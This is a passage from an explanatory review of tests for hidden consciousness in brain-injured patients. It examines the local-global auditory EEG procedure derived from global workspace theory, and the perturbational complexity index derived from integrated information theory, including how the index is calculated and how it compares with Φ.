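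Some evidence for the claim about memory comes from experiments in which a tone precedes a puff of air to the eye, and people learn to blink at the tone. People can learn this without consciously processing the tone if it overlaps with the puff, but learning seems to require consciousness if there is a gap between them, presumably because the brain has to keep the tone in memory until the puff arrives. But Faugeras and colleagues also cite a study in which some patients diagnosed as being in a vegetative state learned to blink at the tone despite the gap. Either these patients were conscious, or keeping a tone in memory doesn't require consciousness.

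### Two rules in one series of tones

Long before this test existed, researchers studied responses to unusual sounds by playing one sound repeatedly and occasionally replacing it with another. The rare sound evokes several waves in the EEG. Strauss and colleagues (2015) describe two of them in *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding*. The mismatch negativity (MMN) peaks about 100 to 250 milliseconds after the sound and comes from auditory areas. The P3b is a slower positive wave over the back of the head that begins at around 300 milliseconds, and Strauss and colleagues think it comes from interactions among many connected areas.

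Several findings suggest that the MMN is automatic. It occurs in people who are dreaming, under anaesthesia or in coma, and it disappears if more than a few seconds separate the sounds. Rohaut and Naccache (2017), in *Disentangling conscious from unconscious cognitive processing with event-related EEG potentials*, contrast the MMN with the P3b, which survives gaps of several minutes and depends heavily on attention and awareness. In the older procedure, the same rare sound evokes both waves, along with an earlier, more automatic part of the P300 called the P3a. These responses can be close together, and brain injury can change their timing and position on the scalp, so it can be hard to tell which of them a patient has.

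To separate them, Bekinschtein, Dehaene and colleagues designed the local-global procedure in *Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities* (2009). Faugeras and colleagues, who used the same protocol, describe it in detail. Each trial is a sequence of five 50-millisecond tones that start 150 milliseconds apart, so the sequence lasts 650 milliseconds. The first four tones are identical, and the fifth is either the same (AAAAA) or different (AAAAB). An interval of 1.35 to 1.65 seconds separates the sequences. In each block, one sequence is frequent (80 per cent of trials) and the other is rare (20 per cent). Every block starts with 20 to 30 repetitions of the frequent sequence so that the listener can learn what to expect. Other blocks use the same design with the two tones swapped.

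In a block where AAAAB is frequent, each AAAAB sequence ends with a change of tone, which breaks the local rule that a tone resembles the ones just before it. After a few repetitions, a listener who is paying attention expects the change. When AAAAA occurs instead, it follows the local rule, since all five tones are the same, but breaks the global rule that sequences in this block end with B. Someone who only compared each tone with the previous few would notice nothing unusual.

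The local effect is the difference between the brain's responses to sequences whose fifth tone differs from the first four and to sequences whose tones are all the same. The global effect is the difference between its responses to rare and frequent sequences. To see why the design separates the two effects, let L be what a changed fifth tone adds to the response and G be what a rare sequence adds.

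| Frequent sequence in the block | Sequence played | Share of the block | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | AAAAA | 80% | baseline |
| AAAAA | AAAAB | 20% | baseline + L + G |
| AAAAB | AAAAB | 80% | baseline + L |
| AAAAB | AAAAA | 20% | baseline + G |

Across two blocks of equal length, half of the rare sequences and half of the frequent ones end in a different tone. The average response is therefore baseline + L/2 + G to a rare sequence and baseline + L/2 to a frequent one, a difference of G. One in five AAAAB sequences is rare, and so is one in five AAAAA sequences, so the average responses to AAAAB and AAAAA differ only by L.

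Wacongne and colleagues, in *Evidence for a hierarchy of predictions* (2011), used a variant of the procedure to confirm that a different fifth tone still evokes an MMN when it is fully predictable. If researchers used only blocks in which AAAAA was frequent, every rare sequence would also contain a local change, so they could not tell the local and global effects apart.

The separation is exact only if a changed fifth tone adds the same amount in both blocks. This is unlikely because the automatic response depends on how common a tone is, and B makes up 4 per cent of the tones when AAAAB is rare and 16 per cent when it is frequent. If the change adds L₁ when AAAAB is rare and L₂ when it is frequent, comparing rare with frequent sequences gives G + (L₁ − L₂)/2, which still includes part of the automatic response.

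This has already caused a dispute. Tzovara and colleagues used a computer program to compare the responses to rare and frequent sequences, and found differences in some patients who were in coma after cardiac arrest. Rohaut and Naccache reply that the program was probably detecting the automatic leftover, which occurs early. When researchers train such a program on sequences with one kind of ending and test it on sequences with the other, its accuracy falls considerably for the early part of the response but not for the late part. If Rohaut and Naccache are right, only a late difference between the responses is a sign of consciousness.

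### The links between the theory and the test

The argument from GNW to the test has several links, and only some of them are part of GNW:

1. To detect a violation of the global rule, the brain must hold information about earlier sequences in mind for several seconds. This is an assumption about the task.
2. Holding information in mind for this long requires the workspace. This is a claim of the theory.
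3. If the listener notices the violation, it ignites the workspace. This is also a claim of the theory, because on GNW noticing something consciously involves ignition.
4. Ignition appears on the scalp as a P3b. This is an added assumption about how neurons produce voltages, although it is an empirical finding that a P3b often accompanies events that people notice.
5. A late difference between the responses to rare and frequent sequences is a P3b. This is an assumption about the measurement.

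The assumption about the task is open to doubt. To learn that a block usually contains AAAAB, the brain needs information from several sequences, but it could store this information as a habit or a gradual change in the connections between neurons, without keeping anything actively in mind. People keep their knowledge of their native language during dreamless sleep, for example, and we don't take this as evidence that they are conscious.

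The brain might produce the global effect without learning which sequence is frequent, simply by reacting whenever a sequence differs from the one before. If the order is random, it would react on 80 per cent of rare trials and 20 per cent of frequent trials, so the average responses would differ. The automatic memory behind the MMN lasts a few seconds, which is longer than the gap between sequences, so the length of the gap can't by itself rule out an automatic explanation of the global effect. The best evidence against such an explanation is that the effect disappears when people stop attending to the tones.

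Bekinschtein and colleagues write that some models "stipulate" that holding information in mind requires consciousness, and they openly describe this as an assumption on which they built their test. The assumption is narrower than GNW. Someone could accept that only conscious people can keep a sequence of tones in mind, reject everything GNW says about long axons and ignition, and still consider the global effect test a good one.

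The link between ignition and the P3b has the opposite weakness, because it could be false even if GNW is true. According to Dehaene and colleagues, the active neurons in the workspace should produce slow negative voltages at the surface of the brain, whereas the P3b is positive. They explain that the active neurons may be a small minority, perhaps 10 per cent, and that the inhibition of the others should produce a larger positive voltage. This is plausible, but it explains a wave that researchers already knew about. If the wave had been negative, a defender of GNW could have said that the active neurons outweighed the inhibited ones. So GNW's prediction of the P3b could not easily have failed.

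If ignition causes a P3b, people who notice the violation should have one, so we should expect the test to be sensitive, at least among people who are following the tones. But to trust a pass, we need the test to be specific, which requires that hardly anything except ignition causes a P3b. GNW doesn't imply this. Even if the theory is right about what inhibits most of the workspace during ignition, some other process could inhibit a large part of the cortex in an unconscious patient. Experiments with people whose state is known give direct evidence about whether a P3b can occur without consciousness.

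In practice, researchers don't check whether the late response looks like a P3b. Perez and colleagues, using a statistical criterion from the 2009 study, counted a patient as showing the global effect if the responses to rare and frequent sequences differed for at least 20 milliseconds at ten or more neighbouring electrodes, out of 256. They looked for differences from 200 milliseconds onwards, and required the difference to be statistically stronger than any earlier one, or equally strong but longer. The difference could be positive or negative and could appear anywhere on the scalp. This flexibility is sensible for patients whose injuries may have altered the shape of the wave. But GNW predicts a sustained response across much of the brain, and a patient can pass with a difference that is neither sustained nor widespread, because it only has to last 20 milliseconds at ten electrodes.

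Perez and colleagues' final step is to infer a conscious state from conscious access. If a patient is conscious of the violation, then by definition she is conscious. This step is hard to dispute, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the late response shows that she is conscious of the violation.

A patient who fails the test, however, might be conscious of something else, such as pain in her leg or a voice in the corridor, and never take in the pattern of tones. We should expect such cases if GNW is true, because it implies that the workspace can hold only one thing at a time and often ignites without any outside stimulus, as when the mind wanders. A defender of the theory should therefore treat a failure as weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

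### The 2009 experiments

Bekinschtein and colleagues tested whether the two effects depended on attention and awareness in healthy people. Perez and colleagues report that all participants showed a global effect when they had to listen to the tones and count the rare sequences. Without instructions, only those who could report the irregularity showed the effect. When participants had to do a demanding visual task while the tones played, they easily missed the rare sequences and the global effect disappeared. The local effect occurred whether or not they attended to the tones.

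These results make a purely automatic explanation of the global effect much less likely. If the brain simply reacted to any sequence that differed from the one before, it is unclear why a visual task should abolish this reaction but not the reaction to a changed fifth tone. The global effect could still reflect an unconscious process that needs attention, since GNW's defenders accept that attention can influence unconscious processing. The experiments cannot exclude this, because the participants who attended to the tones were generally also the ones who noticed the violations.

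Counting raises a similar problem. Someone who counts rare sequences has to recognise each one as a target and update a running total, and the late response could partly reflect this work. The condition without instructions helps, because nobody had to count. But a person who notices a pattern may well think about it or wait for the next exception without being asked.

The participants who did the visual task had no global effect, although they were fully conscious throughout. The experiments with healthy people varied whether participants were conscious of the pattern in the tones, so they support the claim that the effect marks conscious access to that pattern. But they include no observations of unconscious people and so give no direct estimate of the test's specificity.

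Bekinschtein and colleagues also used several recording methods to find out where the responses came from. In functional MRI, violations of the local rule activated auditory cortex, whereas violations of the global rule activated a broad network including frontal, anterior cingulate and parietal areas. MRI is too slow to show when each response began, so they also recorded from electrodes on the scalp and inside the brain. The responses to local violations were early, and those to global violations were late and widespread. All three methods could detect the global effect in individual people. El Karoui and colleagues later recorded from electrodes inside the brains of nine patients with epilepsy (*Event-Related Potential, Time-frequency, and Functional Connectivity Facets*, 2015). They again found a local response confined to auditory cortex and a late, distributed global response.

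GNW predicts this pattern, and the recordings could have come out differently. If the global effect had been confined to auditory cortex, for example, it would have been hard to describe as ignition. The recordings therefore support the link between the task and the workspace better than the scalp wave alone does, but like the scalp wave, they cannot separate experience from the ability to report it.

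The effect can be detected in individuals, which matters because a doctor needs a result for one patient, not a group average. But detection in individuals may be less reliable than the early results suggested. Rutiku and colleagues (2024) found that the procedure detected a P3b in individuals less often than they had expected, and they suggest that this may explain why many patients fail the test.

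In the last part of the study, Bekinschtein and colleagues tested eight patients who could not communicate, four diagnosed as being in a vegetative state and four as being in MCS. Three of the MCS patients showed a global effect, and none of the patients in a vegetative state did. They concluded that only conscious individuals had shown the effect. This assumes that the bedside diagnoses were right, in which case one conscious patient did not show it.

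Eight patients are too few to estimate the test's error rates with much precision. If the three passes had been distributed at random among the patients, all three would have been in the MCS group 1 time in 14. And even if half of all unconscious patients could pass the test, four unconscious patients would all fail 1 time in 16. A doctor who was already confident in GNW and in the added assumptions might reasonably have trusted the test in 2009, but the results from these eight patients alone gave her little reason to. Later studies have included many more patients, and in the large group that Perez and colleagues recorded, the effect was no more common in MCS than in UWS.

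## From integrated information theory to the perturbational complexity index

While GNW starts from the brain and describes how information becomes available across it, IIT starts from experience. Tononi, who proposed the theory in 2004, thinks nobody could infer the existence of experience from facts about neurons alone. He therefore asks which properties every experience has, and what a physical system would have to be like to account for them.

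### From axioms to postulates

IIT's first claim is that experience exists. Nobody can coherently doubt this, because doubting is itself an experience. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) add five axioms, which are properties they consider true of every conceivable experience. They leave out properties that an experience could lack. For example, most experiences include a sense of self, but people report losing it in meditation or on drugs.

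Each axiom has a matching postulate, which is a requirement on the cause-effect power of the physical system behind the experience. A system has cause-effect power if something can affect its state and its state can affect something.

| Axiom | Example | Postulate |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | An experience exists for the person who has it | The system must make a difference to itself |
| Information | Seeing a white wall differs from every other experience | The system's present state must pick out a specific past state and a specific future state |
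| Integration | Seeing the word "BECAUSE" is more than seeing "BE" and seeing "CAUSE" | The system must do this as a whole, in a way that its separate parts could not |
| Exclusion | Someone sees the scene in front of her, not just its left half and not the wall behind her | The system must consist of a definite set of units |
| Composition | Within one experience she can distinguish a book, the colour blue and a blue book | Subsets of the units must have their own causes and effects within the system |

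The postulates do not follow logically from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step as an inference to a good explanation, which relies on further assumptions, such as the existence of a world independent of our experience. Someone could agree that every experience is unified and still deny that its physical basis must be unified too. A film, for example, looks continuous although it consists of separate frames. The axioms are also not equally obvious. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, consider exclusion a reasonable assumption but doubt that introspection reveals it.

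According to IIT, a system is conscious if and only if it satisfies all the postulates. The theory also identifies each experience with a structure made up of the system's causes and effects.

### What "irreducible to its parts" means

A simple example is a system of two units, A and B, each either on or off. At every step, each unit takes the state the other just had, so if A is on and B is off, A will next be off and B on. The pair has four possible states, so a random guess about the next one would be right a quarter of the time, but knowing the present state lets you predict it with certainty. On a logarithmic scale, the improvement over chance is log₂(1 ÷ 0.25), or 2 bits.

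Now suppose we cut the connection from A to B and give B a random signal instead. A still copies B, but B is now equally likely to be on or off. The probability of the original next state drops from 1 to 0.5, and the improvement over chance drops to log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.25), or 1 bit. The cut has destroyed one bit. Cutting the connection from B to A would do the same, and cutting both would destroy two bits. Every way of separating the units makes a difference, so the pair is irreducible. (The full calculation also asks how well the present state identifies the previous one, and keeps the smaller of the two results. Here they are equal.)

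If each unit instead copies its own last state, the present state still determines the next one with certainty, an improvement of 2 bits over chance. But the units do not affect each other, so separating them changes nothing, and they are two systems of one unit each. The pair also fails to form a single system if B copies A while A copies only itself, because B does not affect A. IIT requires every part of a conscious system both to affect the rest and to be affected by it.

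A larger system can be cut in many ways, and IIT uses the cut that makes the least difference. If a system can be cut somewhere without any loss, it doesn't count as a whole, however closely its parts are connected elsewhere. When candidate systems overlap, only the most irreducible one can be conscious. Albantakis and colleagues give the example of a network of three units in which one pair scores 0.17, one member of that pair scores 0.06 on its own, and all three units together score 0.13. The pair scores highest, so it forms its own system, and the third unit is left out even though it is connected to the others.

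For a system picked out in this way, Φ is the summed irreducibility of everything the system's subsets do within it and of the relations between them. This sum is supposed to be the quantity of consciousness. In the 2015 version of the theory, Tononi used Φ for how much the whole structure changes under the least damaging cut. In both versions, Φ measures how far a system's causal powers exceed those of its parts.

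### Why nobody can calculate Φ for a brain

To calculate Φ, we would need a table that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state we could put the system into. For two units that can be on or off, the table has four rows. For 30 units it has more than a billion, and for 300 it has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons, and nobody can put them all into a chosen state even once. Even with the table, we would still have to compare all the ways of cutting every candidate system.

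Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ isn't well defined for a brain, so a much faster computer would not solve the problem. The formulas assume that a system's next state depends only on its present state. At the scales researchers normally use to model the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formulas give no unique answer. They also treat all of a system's states as equally likely, which has no clear meaning for a continuous quantity without exact limits, such as a neuron's voltage.

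The relevant units might be neurons, groups of neurons or something smaller, so IIT also requires researchers to calculate Φ at every scale and select the scale with the highest value. According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has investigated how to do this, and researchers have calculated Φ only for small model networks, never for a real physical system. They take no position on whether a revised theory could avoid these problems. For now, a researcher who accepts IIT and wants to test a patient has to measure something other than Φ.

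### From the theory to a prediction about the brain

Tononi bases his prediction on computer simulations of small networks. In these simulations, a network had a high Φ only if its parts interacted effectively (integration) and it had a large repertoire of states (differentiation). Φ was low if the interactions weakened or the parts became too similar. Integration and differentiation correspond to the axioms of integration and information.

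The cerebral cortex consists of specialised areas with many connections between them. Suppose we briefly stimulate one area. If the areas can no longer influence one another, the activity will stay where it started. If they can, but all react in the same way, it will spread but look much the same everywhere. The activity will be both widespread and varied, with different areas becoming active at different times, only if the areas interact and remain specialised. So if consciousness requires integration and differentiation, the cortex of a conscious person should respond to stimulation with widespread and varied activity.

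This prediction depends on only a small part of IIT. Tononi and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had already linked consciousness to the combination of integration and differentiation in the late 1990s, before IIT existed. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong version of IIT, which identifies consciousness with the theory's mathematical quantities, from a weak version, which only looks for properties of the brain that help explain consciousness. They think the PCI results fit both versions. They also find it hard to imagine anyone developing PCI without some form of IIT, but this point concerns only how the theory inspired the test.

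The prediction also changes what "differentiation" refers to. In the simulations it meant the number of different states that a network could be in, whereas a researcher who stimulates the cortex observes the variety within a single kind of response. One can be high while the other is low. For example, pressing the lever of a music box starts a long and varied tune, but the box may be able to play only that one. A cortex with varied responses plausibly also has a large repertoire of states, but this is an additional assumption.

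Finally, the simulations suggest that a high Φ requires integration and differentiation, but not that these two properties guarantee a high Φ. The theory therefore gives us more reason to expect a complex response from a conscious brain than to conclude that a brain with a complex response is conscious. A doctor who wants to find hidden consciousness needs the second inference. (Whether PCI rises and falls with Φ in systems simple enough to calculate both is a separate question.)

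### Why researchers stimulate the brain

IIT is about how the parts of a system can affect one another, which recordings of ongoing activity do not reliably show. Two areas may become active together because one drives the other, or because a third area drives both. Many isolated groups of neurons firing at random would also produce a highly varied recording, so a measure of variety alone would give them a high score.

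A magnetic pulse starts at a known place and time, so averaging the responses to many pulses leaves mostly the activity the pulse caused. Casali and colleagues argue that random noise, muscle activity, isolated groups of neurons and shared inputs therefore have very little effect on PCI. The pulse also acts directly on the cortex. Signals from a sound have to pass through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that can hold back signals from the senses, but *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* notes that magnetic stimulation bypasses the thalamus.

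According to IIT, we would have to put a system into every possible state to learn its full causal powers. Stimulating one or a few places on the cortex samples only a tiny fraction of these interventions, but unlike passive recording, it does intervene on the system.

In practice, recordings made without stimulation may still be good enough to tell some states of consciousness apart. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* describes a large-scale computer model of the brain in which the same conditions produced both complex responses to stimulation and complex spontaneous activity. It also reports that suitable measures of spontaneous activity distinguished wakefulness from anaesthesia in real recordings. If similar measures work as well in patients, the argument for stimulation will be mainly theoretical.

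### The sleep experiment of 2005

PCI grew out of an experiment on sleep. In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep*, Massimini, Ferrarelli and colleagues (2005) asked why consciousness fades when we fall asleep, even though the brain remains active. They suspected that areas of the cortex stop communicating effectively. To test this, they recorded the EEG of six volunteers while stimulating the premotor cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that helps prepare movements, first while the volunteers were quietly awake and then during non-REM (non-rapid eye movement) sleep. People woken from non-REM sleep early in the night often report little or no experience.

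When the volunteers were awake, the stimulated area responded after about 15 milliseconds, and a sequence of waves then travelled to connected areas several centimetres away. In non-REM sleep the initial response was stronger, but it died out quickly and did not spread.

The initial response was stronger during sleep, so the sleeping cortex was not simply harder to activate. But the response had little effect elsewhere, as we would expect if sleep disrupts integration. The experiment could not show that this disruption makes consciousness fade, since sleep changes much else in the brain. It also left differentiation largely untested, because the response did not spread and researchers could not see whether distant areas would have reacted differently from one another. And it provided no common scale on which researchers could place a single person.

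### How to calculate PCI

Casali and colleagues designed PCI to provide such a scale. The calculation has six steps:

1. Stimulate one place on the cortex, typically 150 to 250 times, while 60 electrodes record the EEG, then average the responses.
2. Use the voltages on the scalp to estimate the electric currents at many points, or sources, on the cortex. Different patterns of current can produce the same voltages, so this step relies on a model of the head and a rule for choosing between the patterns.
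3. Use a statistical test to decide when the current at each source is strong enough to count as a response to the pulse.
4. Record the results for roughly the first 300 milliseconds in a matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the source was significantly active at that moment and 0 if it was not.
5. Treat the matrix as one long string of digits and count how many patterns are needed to describe it.
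6. Adjust this count for the length of the string and the proportion of 1s in it.

The count in the fifth step uses a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It divides a string into components from left to right. As *Beyond Typical Strings* (2026) puts the rule, each step finds the longest match with the earlier text and extends it by one new symbol. The match may overlap with the stretch that copies it. Applied to three strings of 16 digits, the rule gives these results:

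| String | Components | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0000000000000000 | 0, 000000000000000 | 2 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 |
| 0001101001000101 | 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 | 6 |

In the first string, everything after the first 0 repeats it, so the second component runs to the end. In the second string, both digits are new when they first appear, and the rest is repetition. In the third, the repetition keeps stopping. After the first 0, the next two 0s repeat it but the 1 does not, so the second component is 001. The next component is 10, because 1 has already appeared but 10 has not. The last component, 101, appeared earlier, but the string ends before anything new follows it.

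The sixth step is necessary because a string's count depends on its length and on its mix of digits as well as on its patterns. If c is the number of components, L is the length of the string and p is the proportion of 1s, then:

PCI = (c × log₂L) ÷ (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the source entropy, which is 1 when half the digits are 1s, about 0.47 when a tenth of them are, and 0 when all the digits are the same. A very long random string has about L × H ÷ log₂L components, so PCI is the number of components in the brain's response divided by the number we would expect in a random string with the same proportion of 1s. A response with no patterns would score about 1.

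The formula is suitable only for long strings. For the alternating string above it gives 0.75, higher than any awake person in the 2013 study, although the string follows a simple repeating pattern. For the irregular string it gives 1.57, well above the supposed maximum of 1, and for the string of zeros it gives no value, because H is 0. With a thousand sources and 300 moments, the string would have 300,000 digits. An alternating string of that length would still have only three components, but it would score about 0.0002. Even for long strings the maximum is only approximate, since *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) shows that very long finite strings can score above 1.

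PCI adjusts for the proportion of 1s, so a small response does not automatically score low. A few 1s scattered at random across the matrix could score close to 1. A local response scores low because its 1s are close together in space and time and so form a simple pattern. The statistical threshold is therefore important, because scattered false detections would look like complexity. Casali and colleagues warn that PCI is reliable only when the pulse produces a significant response in the cortex.

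### Weak and strong pulses in sleep

A measure of how far activity spreads would often have distinguished the sleeping volunteers of 2005 from the same people awake, but Casali and colleagues show why it would not always work. In one volunteer, a pulse that induced an electric field of 90 volts per metre in the cortex caused a widespread and varied response during wakefulness, with a PCI of 0.51. During non-REM sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response, with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse, which induced a field of 160 volts per metre, also during non-REM sleep, activated many regions for a few hundred milliseconds, but their activity was steady and uniform, and PCI was only 0.23.

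Stronger stimulation made the sleeping brain's response much larger without making it much more complex, which is why the index has to measure differentiation as well as spread. The comparison was not perfectly controlled because, according to the study's protocol, the weaker pulses went to the premotor cortex and the stronger ones to an area involved in sensation and movement. This probably matters little, because neither the strength nor the site of stimulation had a significant effect on PCI in people who were awake.

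### The 2013 results

Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions from 52 people, 32 of them healthy and 20 with brain injuries. The table shows 206 of these sessions. The 32 people in the first row include the 24 in the second and the six in the third.

| Group | People | Sessions | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 110 | 0.44 to 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Healthy, in non-REM sleep or under anaesthesia | 24 | 42 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.23 |
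| Healthy, partly sedated | 6 | 6 | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.39 |
| UWS | 6 | 15 | 0.19 to 0.31 | 0.24 |
| MCS | 6 | 15 | 0.32 to 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Emerged from MCS | 6 | 14 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 4 | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.57 |

The other two sessions came from one volunteer, whose PCI was 0.39 while falling asleep and 0.46 in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage when most vivid dreams occur. The volunteer reported a dream on waking from REM sleep. This result suggests that PCI does not simply measure whether someone is awake, but it comes from a single case.

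Among the healthy volunteers, the lowest PCI during wakefulness was well above the highest PCI in non-REM sleep or anaesthesia. The three anaesthetics used, midazolam, propofol and xenon, act on the brain in different ways. PCI fell with all of them, so the fall is unlikely to be a side effect of one drug. Just after the pulse, complexity grew at a similar rate in every state, but after about 100 milliseconds it levelled off in unconscious people and kept growing in those who were awake.

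PCI was intermediate in most patients in MCS and in the partly sedated volunteers, who responded only to loud or repeated calls or to gentle shaking. Casali and colleagues interpret such values as intermediate levels of consciousness, which fits IIT's claim that consciousness comes in degrees. But PCI is calculated from an average over many pulses, so someone who drifted in and out of consciousness during a session might also have an intermediate value.

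The gap between the patient groups is much narrower than the gap among the healthy volunteers. The highest value in UWS was 0.31, and the lowest in MCS was 0.32. With so few patients, one more could easily have closed the gap. Casali and colleagues also hadn't chosen a cut-off in advance, so the ranges only describe the patients they tested. Later studies used a fixed cut-off and larger samples. The patients' diagnoses came from the CRS-R, which can be wrong even when researchers repeat it, as they did here four times within a week.

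Some of the recordings were not an independent test of the idea behind PCI. Those from sleep, from midazolam and from 12 of the 20 patients came from earlier studies, in which the researchers had already found that responses became local or uniform when people lost consciousness. They then designed the index to detect this difference, so its success on the same recordings was to be expected. The propofol and xenon recordings, from 12 people, were new, and the clear separation they showed between wakefulness and anaesthesia is better evidence. But the researchers knew which condition each recording came from. They describe the study as hypothesis-generating, which is fair for a first test on this scale.

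They acknowledge several limits. Damaged cortex was one, and they used brain scans to avoid it. In some patients, breaks in the skull or implanted drains made one or more of the four planned sites inaccessible. They also considered twenty patients too few and called for a larger, independent sample to check whether patients in MCS always score higher than unconscious people.

They also wanted to test people who are conscious but cut off from their surroundings, such as dreamers and people given the anaesthetic ketamine. They proposed studying patients diagnosed with UWS whose brains respond consistently to spoken instructions, like the woman who imagined playing tennis. If such patients had low PCI values even when the pulse landed on healthy tissue, it would be hard to keep treating a low PCI as evidence that someone is unconscious.

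## Does the perturbational complexity index measure integrated information?

Nobody knows the value of Φ for any brain, so nobody can check PCI against it directly. Researchers can still compare the definitions of Φ and PCI, and calculate similar quantities for small artificial networks.

### Two different calculations

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (*The strength of weak integrated information theory*, 2022) and Barrett and colleagues point out most of the differences in this table.

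| | Φ | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The probability of every next state, starting from every possible state | The average response to a pulse at one place and one strength |
| Calculation | How much the system's causes and effects depend on its being a whole | How many patterns it takes to describe the response |
| Parts | Compares the possible cuts, and all the candidate systems that overlap | Makes no cuts, and treats the recorded cortex as one system |
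| Scale | Whichever units, time steps and states give the highest value | Patches of cortex that are active or inactive from one moment to the next |
| What the number describes | The system in its present state | A session of 150 to 250 pulses |

The difference in scale matters because the right scale for Φ may be as fine as single neurons, whereas each source in an EEG recording mixes the activity of a great many neurons. Barrett and colleagues observe that no precise formula relates features of the EEG to the information that neurons store or pass on.

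They conclude that PCI is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation to it. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's, because we can calculate a rocket's path with both and put a limit on how much the results differ. Gross domestic product gives some indication of a country's standard of living, but no formula links the two, so it is only a proxy. Nobody can put a limit on the gap between PCI and a brain's Φ, because the current formulas don't give a brain a definite Φ.

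### Systems on which they should disagree

In a large network of logic gates arranged in layers, with connections that run only forwards, a pulse to the first layer can set off a different, irregular pattern in each later layer. The response is then widespread and hard to compress, so PCI is high. But no later layer affects an earlier one, so the network is reducible and its Φ is zero. This example is less of a problem for using PCI on patients than on systems built in other ways, because the cortex has many connections in both directions.

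Φ could also be high where PCI is low, as in an example that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used against IIT in 2014. The example is a flat grid of inactive logic gates, each connected to its nearest neighbours. Barrett and colleagues accept that Φ grows without limit as the grid gets larger. If each gate turns on whenever an odd number of its neighbours were on a moment earlier, a pulse to one gate will spread across the grid as a pattern that keeps copying itself. A short description captures the whole response, so PCI should be low for a large grid.

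Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid's experience would be minimal despite its high Φ. It would be an unchanging experience of empty space, with no sense of time. They suggest describing a state of consciousness with several quantities, such as the average of Φ over time, how much the cause-effect structure varies, and how complex that structure is. For the inactive grid, only average Φ would be large. This makes the example less of a problem for IIT, although the theory still implies that the grid is conscious. The reply also makes PCI look more like a measure of how complex an experience is than a measure of Φ.

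Silent neurons are a more realistic case. According to IIT, inactive neurons, which could fire but don't, can contribute to an experience, whereas inactivated neurons, which cannot fire, perhaps because a drug blocks them, do not. An ordinary EEG would show silence in both cases. A magnetic pulse could evoke a response from the inactive neurons but not from the inactivated ones, so PCI comes closer to Φ than a passive recording does, but only for neurons that the pulse recruits. A patch of cortex that would respond to some other input, but not to this pulse, can add to Φ and still appear in the PCI matrix as a row of zeros.

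### What simulations have found

These examples show that PCI and Φ can diverge, and simulations can help estimate how often they do. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, generated 2,032 random networks of three to six units. Each unit was on or off, and it turned on if the excitation it received exceeded the inhibition by at least one connection. For each network they calculated the 2014 version of Φ in every state and took the highest value, which they treat as the network's capacity for consciousness. They then started the network from each possible state, let it run, and applied simpler measures to the record of its activity, including Lempel-Ziv complexity, the kind of pattern count that PCI uses.

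The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the highest Φ. A value of 1 means that the measure puts the networks in the same order as Φ does, and 0 means no relation between the two orders.

| Measure | All networks | Without the simplest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Φ*, a version of integrated information for recorded data | 0.82 | 0.70 |
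| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The simplest networks are those whose highest Φ was 0, because they were reducible, or exactly 1, which usually meant a one-way loop. Part of the agreement came merely from telling these two kinds apart.

Networks with low complexity nearly always had a low Φ, but those with high complexity had Φ values ranging from low to high. Nilsen and colleagues therefore think that the simple measures could serve as negative markers, with low scores indicating a low Φ. But doctors looking for hidden consciousness want a high score that they can trust. If brains resembled these networks, IIT would give us more reason to trust a low PCI than a high one.

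The study tested the idea behind PCI rather than PCI itself. The researchers set every unit of each network to every possible state, which nobody can do to a brain, and they did not adjust the pattern count as PCI does. Their data were more complete than magnetic stimulation can supply, but their strings were much shorter than PCI requires.

They also compared Φ with its 2008 version. The state-by-state rank correlation between the two was only 0.62, so a measure that tracked one version perfectly would track the other only moderately well. Casali and colleagues published PCI in 2013, between these versions, and the theory has changed again since.

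True approximations of Φ exist for small networks. One considers only the cuts that separate a single unit from the rest, and its results correlated almost perfectly with Φ. But it still requires the full table of transitions, and the computation still grows exponentially. For the exact calculation, each extra unit multiplies the computation more than fiftyfold.

Other simulations suggest the same conclusion. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) proposed a measure that combines compression with the idea of integration. The measure ranked ten kinds of three-unit network much as Φ did, but agreed less well with Φ on networks of four and five units. *Simulation Study of Two Measures of Integrated Information* (Jois and Nagaraj, 2017) tested the same measure on simple connection patterns that occur in nervous systems, and found that it differed from the earliest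 version of Φ in counter-intuitive ways.

The most direct comparison with PCI used a model closer to a brain. Ibáñez-Molina and Iglesias-Parro (2018), in *A Comparison between Theoretical and Experimental Measures of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, simulated a network of oscillators with connections based on anatomy. Each oscillator has its own rhythm and pulls its neighbours' rhythms towards it, so groups of areas can synchronise. The researchers disturbed the network to calculate PCI and compared the result with Φ. The two measures were statistically related, but far from perfectly. This is some evidence that PCI carries information about Φ. But the model mainly captures synchronisation, and other properties of a real cortex might strengthen or weaken the relationship.

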